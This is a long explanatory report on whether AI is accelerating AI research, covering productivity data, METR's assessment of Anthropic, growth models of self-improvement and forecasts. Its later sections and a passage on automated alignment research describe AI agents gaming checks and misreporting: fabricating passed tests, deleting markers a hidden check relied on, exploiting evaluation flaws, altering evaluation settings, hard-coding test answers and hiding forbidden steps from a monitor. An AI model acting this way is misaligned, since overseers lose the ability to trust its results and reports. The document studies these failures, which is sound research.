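AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. The chip's designers checked the change and included it in an upcoming TPU. The software that turns such designs into physical circuits also found the same saving independently, so AlphaEvolve's only contribution was finding it earlier in the design process.

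By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, according to Novikov and colleagues. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described one of its circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the next generation of chips. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a small store of quickly accessible data, while similar work had previously taken people months. It reduced unnecessary writing of data in Spanner, Google's database system, by 20%, and led to a compiler technique that cuts the storage software needs by nearly 9%.

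Novikov and colleagues give no new figure for Gemini's training time and do not say whether the feedback loop has become shorter. The largest training gains they report come from outside Google. The chemistry software company Schrödinger made its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast to train and run. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and improved its quality. These companies' code may have had more room for improvement, since specialists had already tuned Google's kernel.

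### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

AlphaEvolve works on problems that people select one at a time, while other AI agents now do much of the everyday programming at AI companies. Anthropic says that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

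AI can write a large share of the code without speeding up the work by as much. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code. If AI did all of it instantly, the other 60% would remain, and the researcher would be at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. Some of the time saved also goes into checking the code. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that Claude now also reviews every proposed change.

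The extra code also includes work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that together reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, Anthropic would probably have left most of those errors alone, so the four years shouldn't be counted as labor saved.

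Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in July 2026 that the increase still implies a large gain. He calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone would have made individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive.

### Asking people how much AI helps them

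In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with its model Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the median for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, was twice as much. Todd doubts the size of both figures because a METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

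Other estimates are lower. A survey published in May by METR (2026) asked separately about the speed and the value of people's work. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay by an outside observer, estimates the effect on engineering at two companies.

| What the estimate measures | Whose estimate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Output with Opus 4.6 | Anthropic researchers | 2× |
| Output with Mythos Preview | Anthropic researchers | 4× |
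| Speed of work with AI tools | Respondents to METR's survey | 3× |
| Value of work with AI tools | Respondents to METR's survey | 1.4–2× |
| Speed of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic | *My picture of the present in AI* | 1.4× at the start of 2026, then 1.6× |

METR expects speed to rise more than value. A researcher who can make charts three times as fast may make three times as many, but the extra charts are probably less useful. Some of the disagreement in the table may therefore come from differences in the questions asked rather than in the facts.

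An experiment could avoid relying on people's impressions by randomly choosing which tasks they may use AI for. METR ran such an experiment again, but in February 2026 it judged the new data unreliable (METR, 2026). More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those developers benefit most from AI, the experiment underestimates its effect. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably measure the time spent on a task when developers ran several agents at once.

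Anthropic also used staff opinion to judge risk in its February 2026 risk report, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found this evidence inadequate. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold. The lowest answer available was "less than 50%", so even if every respondent had chosen it, a wide range of possible risk would have remained.

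Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them had never directly answered the question, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting this as a no. METR also thought the survey's title and wording might lead people to understate what the model could do. Questions about personal productivity seem to have the opposite bias.

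METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated a scientific field. It also objected that ruling out full automation isn't enough. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up greatly.

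### Research with a fixed goal

AI agents are already very good at research when someone else has defined success. Anthropic tests each new model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster while still passing certain checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as real training speedups.

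In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied agents to alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. They chose ten failures that have benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model to fail less often.

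In each round, an agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chooses a method and writes a short paper describing it. A separate monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a program the agent can't alter scores the result on three to five benchmarks. The rounds continue for up to 48 hours.

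For each benchmark, the program calculates the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the new method has closed. It combines these shares with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 average 0.57, but their geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4. The system also rejects any method that significantly reduces the model's general ability.

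Scores rose for all ten failures. The top method for each failure also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents could work on only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their performance. This result is better founded, because agents with and without a human idea could all revise their methods.

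In one experiment that came close to having a model improve its successor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples. On the ten failures, the trained model scored close to the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The two may not be equally well aligned overall, because the agent worked only on behavior that the benchmarks measured.

Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score. Others imitated the benchmarks in their training data or hid a forbidden step from the monitor.

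### Choosing what to research

People still chose the failures and the benchmarks. To compare models' judgement with people's, Anthropic found 129 points in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 points where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

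*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can recognise good proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers strongly preferred one to the other. Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would do so 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error with 92 pairs is about ten percentage points, so the model did little or no better than chance.

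The task is hard even for experts. Judging by the human figure, they would disagree almost a quarter of the time, even on pairs chosen for strong preferences. This work has no equivalent of AlphaEvolve's scoring function, and experts may be wrong about which project would succeed.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals from six models with human papers from 2026. The models generated the proposals from the literature of four fields up to 2025. The proposals shared many topics and methods with the papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. In a blind review, experts expected the proposals to succeed less often than the papers and gave the lowest ratings to proposals with no human counterpart, which suggests that these were not good ideas that people had missed.

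Weak judgement limits what agents can do alone, but they may still speed up research that people direct. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling things up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that agents are good at this kind of work.

### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

If AI is speeding up research substantially, models should improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to check this. METR's staff had access for eleven weeks between August and October and interviewed about 15 employees. They also examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

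The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval doesn't include all the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

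Unreleased internal models make it much harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a single large jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could make this argument from the public models alone. However, outsiders can't test the internal models.

Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have developed that technique without help from AI. METR thinks other factors contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026),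 METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

Readers can't check the 80% figure. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to say that it relied on redacted evidence, and it adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI are among the redacted parts. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its full version.

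Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In August Anthropic said publicly that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

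If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up individual researchers by much more. Suppose half of the earlier progress came from more training compute and half from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as labor. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the pace with the same computing power takes nine times as much labor. Cotra estimates a factor of about ten after allowing for uncertainty and for improvements becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a factor of about 12 with its internal models. The agreement is suggestive, but one figure comes from a rough model and the other from the kind of self-report that has misled researchers before.

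## Models of whether self-improvement accelerates

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this estimate covers only one point in time. The speed could stay at this level, or each gain could bring the next one sooner. Growth models, which economists developed to study innovation in general, show what determines which of these happens.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

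Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software. If *A* doubles, training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power. Let *L* be the research effort that goes into improving the software. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, *A* grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*b*) · *L*^*a*

The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. With *a* = 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *A*^(−*b*) · *L*^*a*. If *L* stays the same and *b* = 0.5, each doubling of *A* takes 41% longer than the one before, so a constant growth rate requires ever more research effort.

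Now suppose AI does all the research. More efficient software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so assume that *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*a*−*b*), which rises if *a* exceeds *b* and falls if *a* is smaller. The values below are illustrative, with a first doubling of 12 months in both cases.

| Doubling of *A* | *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.5 |
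|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 11.2 months | 12.9 months |
| 11th | 6 months | 24 months |
| 21st | 3 months | 48 months |

Each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last in the first case and about 7% more in the second. In the first case, even an endless series of doublings would take only about 15 years, after which *A* would be infinite. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of growth an "intelligence explosion". Since *A* can't really become infinite, the assumptions would have to fail at some point, but the equation doesn't show when. In this model, an intelligence explosion follows only if *a* exceeds *b*, whereas I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that could design better machines.

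### Partial automation and scarce computing power

The first case also assumes that AI does everything. Suppose instead that people still do part of the research:

*L* = *N*^*s* · *H*^(1−*s*)

Here *N* is the work AI does, *H* is the work people do, and *s* is the weight given to AI's work. If *N* grows with *A* while *H* stays fixed, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*as*−*b*). With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, progress accelerates only if *s* is above 83%. If *s* is 70%, each doubling takes about 6% longer than the last, even though AI does most of the research.

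Computing power can have the same effect, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Let *H* now stand for a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. If labor and computing power have equal weight, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. This formula may still overestimate progress, since it assumes that extra labor can always make up for missing chips. If every project needs a certain number of experiments, the number of chips limits the speed of progress, however much AI labor is available.

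Nobody knows how far labor can replace computing power in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The two versions of their model gave conflicting answers.

One reply to the computing objection is that efficient software makes experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them. That helps only if small experiments show what will work in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements in algorithms mostly benefited large training runs. They give an extreme example in which a model's capability is

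*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*

where *T* is the computing power used for training. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were scaling up and had reason to look for them. If chips became scarce, people or AI systems might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

In practice, the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold each year, and better AI can bring in money to buy more. This loop could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, but it is slower and depends on people outside the AI companies. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

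### An estimate of the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and AI researchers, replaced the assumption that *L* grows in proportion to *A* with quantities that someone could measure. In their model, better software raises a model's capability, capability raises research effort, and effort produces better software. They call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if it continues without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. That requires

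(*a*/*b*) × (effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

where the gains in effort and efficiency are proportional.

They estimated *a*/*b* from historical growth rates. For the growth rate *A*^(−*b*) · *L*^*a* to stay constant, *a* times the growth rate of *L* must equal *b* times the growth rate of *A*. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which puts *a*/*b* at about 1, the boundary between the two cases in the table.

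They measured capability by Epoch AI's index. Doubling the computing power used to train a model raises its score by about 4.5 points, and they assumed that doubling software efficiency does the same. To keep each doubling of efficiency from taking longer than the last, each point must then raise research effort by at least 15%, so that a 4.5-point gain roughly doubles it.

To roughly estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, this is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

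Some of the errors in this calculation make the feedback look stronger than it is. The fourfold gain is probably too high, as the economists say, and it applies only to people's labor, which is one part of research effort. The figure is also for Mythos Preview, not the model whose score the economists used.

Other errors could work in the opposite direction. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the gain per point may have grown. For example, if productivity last doubled over four points, the recent gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which software efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. Using that estimate and leaving their other values unchanged would make *a*/*b* about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so even the 9% average would exceed it.

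Whitfill and Cunningham seem well aware of this. In their July 2026 summary for METR, they call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft", say the evidence for the various bottlenecks is not overwhelming, and write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". The paper's negative result is best read as a fairly weak claim about the present.

### Why an acceleration might stop

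Self-improvement can also accelerate for a while and then slow down. If a kernel already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. And if AI speeds up only some parts of training, the time taken by the other parts limits the total gain (Amdahl's law). For example, AlphaEvolve made one kernel much faster but reduced Gemini's training time by only 1%. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to be better at some parts of model training than others.

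*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples and quickly takes the low-hanging ones. METR found this pattern when it had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model used in a public competition. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% increase in training speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly.

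AI might also rapidly get better at optimising its own training code, where a program can check the results, without improving as fast at work that is harder to check. The growth model's feedback loop requires only the first kind of improvement, so in the model AI research can accelerate while most of the economy barely changes.

### A search for faster discovery

If AI is speeding up research in general, public records of discoveries might show it. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for a change in the pace of discovery around January 2026, whether or not anyone credited AI with the discoveries.

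| Field | Examples | METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws | OpenSSL, an encryption library: 6 in 2025, 39 by early August 2026. The browser Firefox: 210 in 2025, 342 by early August | Sharp acceleration |
| Mathematics | New combinatorics papers: 377 in January 2026, 743 in July | Likely acceleration, but hard to measure |
| Optimisation | Strength of the chess program Stockfish: about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no recent change | No clear acceleration |

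The number of discoveries can grow faster than their value. In the first half of 2026, the number of known security flaws grew 45% over the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited grew only 10%, though exploitation often comes later. In mathematics, METR found three problems on well-known lists that people had solved with AI in 2026, and called this weak evidence.

Optimisation is the field most like AI research, and METR tracked seven measures of it, including training speed for small neural networks and the theoretical exponent for matrix multiplication. AI contributed to records in only two of them. METR found this puzzling because systems such as TTT-Discover had set records so cheaply. This may be partly because people spent far more on searching for security flaws. Companies also have good reasons to keep improvements to their own software secret. OpenAI,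 for instance, has said that a training process run by its GPT-5.6 Sol model produced improvements that made text generation over 15% more efficient, a gain that would not appear in any of METR's seven measures. The public data are therefore evidence against a general acceleration in optimisation up to August, but they are weak evidence about progress inside the AI companies.

### Forecasts

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Such an AI would be so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

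Their main reason is METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they infer that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They then projected the trend forward in several ways. If progress continues at its recent rate, with no further acceleration, the superhuman researcher would arrive before the end of 2027. Extrapolating from employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full growth model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup, gives a median date of February 2027.

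The agreement between these methods is weak evidence because several of them use the same data from one company. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, most of the forecasts would move later together. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported almost no change in its forecast dates, so a single report caused the large shift that followed. These forecasters' record is mixed but not bad. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, and they later revised that figure to about 75%.

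The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives much later dates for a different milestone. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as an AI system on the market that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, gave a date of 2047.

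An AI that can replace AI researchers inside one company might not meet this standard, because it might lack skills that other occupations need, cost too much or remain unreleased. But different definitions can't explain the whole gap. The Futures group's second milestone, beating top experts at virtually all tasks, requires at least as much ability, and the group sees a substantial chance of reaching it before 2028. The median expert on the panel gave a 25% chance of general intelligence by 2039, assuming it arrives this century.

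The panel answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic came out, and at least one of its short-term forecasts soon looked too slow. Panelists expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three to four hours. Mythos Preview reached three hours and six minutes on that measure in May, while the survey was still open. This is a reason to think the panel's dates are somewhat late, but skill at software tasks doesn't reliably predict how soon AI will do every office job.

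In an earlier survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The survey had only 18 participants, and some may have interpreted the question differently.

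### The sceptics' case and the companies' replies

Salvaggio argues that what people count as the "self" in self-improvement affects what they think the system can do. An improvement loop needs a way to tell which changes are good. Tests can provide this for code, but choosing a research question or recognising a dead end still requires human judgement. A company might therefore automate most of its programming and still need people for the steps that limit the loop's speed.

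Salvaggio also expects a closed loop to lose variety, much as a microphone near its own speaker turns sound into noise. Copies of a model share the same training and tend to converge on the same ideas. In one small-scale example, a model wrote its own training instructions, which became nearly identical within a few rounds. As further evidence, Salvaggio cites an experiment that gave AI agents the research questions from human papers not yet published and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents could build the software for their experiments, but they didn't change course when an approach had obviously failed.

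The point about human judgement is strong, but the growth model doesn't require a single "self", and people can take part in the loop. So whether agents can choose their own research questions matters less than how much progress people would gain by choosing for them. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that more work by AI isn't enough to show that such a loop is sustained.

Computing power may also explain part of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that faster growth in training compute was not a big factor, but thinks more computing power for experiments probably was. If so, part of the acceleration would last only as long as Anthropic could keep adding chips at that pace. Tadepalli also notes that METR studied only AI research. Going from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts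 in every field may require data from those fields, some of which can only come from real-world tests. For example, a drug trial takes as long as the disease and the treatment require, however quickly AI designs the drug. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, likewise expects a year or more of rapid progress from AI coding assistants but not a fast takeoff.

Anthropic concedes some of this. It says AI able to design its own successor would need enough computing power and is "not inevitable", but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Cotra reports that Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public says the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic responds to the objection about judgement by saying that most progress comes from scaling up and fixing what breaks. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck or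 strongly diminishing returns at the company, though outsiders can't examine the redacted evidence.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A company short of chips would be unlikely to do this unless it expected the models to be useful. But the growth model depends on how much progress resulted from that computing power, which the figure doesn't measure. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish what share of their research budgets goes to running AI and how many of their technical advances AI produced.

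## Experiments on how self-modification goes wrong

A higher score does not always mean a better system, though the growth models assume it does. Experiments have found two exceptions. One is reward hacking. The other is a change that makes a system better at its tasks but weakens something nobody scored, such as its tendency to refuse requests for malicious software.

### Removing the markers that a check relied on

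Zhang and colleagues saw a simple case of reward hacking when they gave the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own scaffold, a goal other than solving coding tasks. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text instead of running the command. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed in a thousandth of a second, but it had run none. The researchers wanted the system to find a scaffold that prevented these made-up results.

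Their check relied on markers that an agent's code added to the record of the conversation whenever the agent really used a tool. The model had no reason to write these markers itself, so a marker in its own text meant that it was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for avoiding false tool calls. If it avoided them completely, it could earn up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks.

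In the only run, which lasted 150 rounds, the two best agents scored 1.67 and a perfect 2.0. The agent that scored 1.67 came from a series of edits that improved the records of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a reported tool call when no tool had run. These edits partly solved the underlying problem. The agent that scored 2.0 appeared after only two edits. Its code no longer wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The check then found nothing because the model had no markers to imitate, but the underlying problem remained.

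The edit looks like an ordinary programming change rather than deliberate sabotage. A comment in the new code describes it as using a structured format instead of text markers. A search that selects high-scoring agents will favor a change like this whether or not the model that wrote it understood the effect.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents, and they report that reward hacking was more frequent when they didn't. Hiding the code did not prevent reward hacking here, because the agents could still edit the code that produced the evidence being checked. The experiment had only one run and three tasks, so it shows that agents can get around a hidden check this way but not how often they do.

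In an earlier case, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for finding faster GPU kernels, in February 2025 and claimed very large speedups. After outsiders questioned the results, the company acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the check for correct output. Tampering has also occurred outside small experiments. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 some of its agents changed evaluation settings on the company's own research computers.

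### How often a better score is misleading

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper that Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) later reprinted in *SpecBench*, measured how often a visible score rises without a matching gain on a more realistic test. The researchers work at Weco AI, a company that makes research agents. They used two kinds of task:

- In 43 tasks from KernelBench, an agent had to speed up a GPU kernel. The agent saw how fast the kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernel into a complete training program and measured how fast the training ran.
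- In 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, which uses AtCoder's optimisation contests, the agent saw its score on a limited set of test cases. The researchers used the full hidden set.

A run counted as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden result did not. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each made three attempts at every task in five configurations, with 100 steps per attempt, for about 2,400 runs in total. Four of the configurations included a possible remedy called retrospection, in which the model reviews the history of the search for signs that it is exploiting the test. If it finds any, later prompts include a warning.

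| When the model reviewed the search | Reward hacking on KernelBench | Reward hacking on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Across all configurations, the rates were 73.8% on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench. Some edits were clear exploits. For example, an agent could switch off the calculation of gradients, which training needs, or write a kernel that works only for the sizes in the test. But a genuine improvement can also fit the definition, so the agents did not necessarily cheat on three quarters of the kernels. As AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini showed, a much faster kernel may shorten training only slightly, and a small measurement error could hide that gain. On ALE-Bench,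 the definition includes ordinary overfitting.

On KernelBench, Zhao and colleagues compared the share of tasks with a visible gain to the share with a real one. The gap grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The agents seem to have found most of the real improvements early, after which the search mainly found changes that suited the test. This is a problem for self-improvement because its promised benefits depend on long runs.

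Retrospection does not reliably reduce reward hacking. On KernelBench, it lowered the rate by 17 to 19 points in two configurations. Reviewing 15% of steps helped but reviewing 10% or 20% did not, which is hard to explain, so some of these differences may just reflect variation between runs. On ALE-Bench, reviewing each new best score raised the rate by about 21 points. Such reviews leave the score itself unchanged, and the search still favors whatever raises it.

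None of the models was consistently more honest than the others. Without retrospection, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on KernelBench (84.0%) and the lowest on ALE-Bench (33.3%), while GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest on KernelBench (70.5%) and the highest on ALE-Bench (55.7%). The ALE-Bench rates are very uncertain because there were only ten tasks.

Despite the paper's title, the agents in this study improved code for outside tasks and never changed themselves. So the results are evidence about the search process that self-modifying systems also use, but not about self-modification itself.

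*SpecBench* applies the same idea to 30 larger programs, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. With every model, agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed the hidden ones. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler instead produced a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests.

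But a gap doesn't always come from cheating. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. Nobody had developed this compiler against *SpecBench*'s visible tests, so the gap can't have come from gaming them and instead shows that they were incomplete. Finding out whether an agent exploited the visible tests requires reading its code.

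### An agent that cheated less after being rewritten

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from the same company. Its system, AIDE², starts with a simple agent that tries to improve programs, then repeatedly rewrites that agent's scaffold. In an eight-day run, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven.

AIDE² uses two scores. An agent sees a public score while it works on a task, but the system uses a score on hidden data to decide whether to keep that version of the agent. A version that only learns to exploit the public score therefore has no advantage.

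The researchers tested for reward hacking on GPU kernels, which they had not used to choose the rewrites. In 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, they checked whether a kernel that ran faster on its own also made training faster.

| Agent | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| Best agent after 47 rewrites | 39% |
| Best agent after 85 rewrites | 32% |
| Agent that Weco AI's engineers developed over two years | 39% |

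The fall from 55% to 32% is a difference of nine combinations out of 38, all from one run, so it could partly be luck. Still, the separate scores make a real decrease plausible. Every prompt the final agent uses for writing code also includes a reminder that hidden data will determine the score. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which rewrites reduced the cheating, and 32% is still a high rate.

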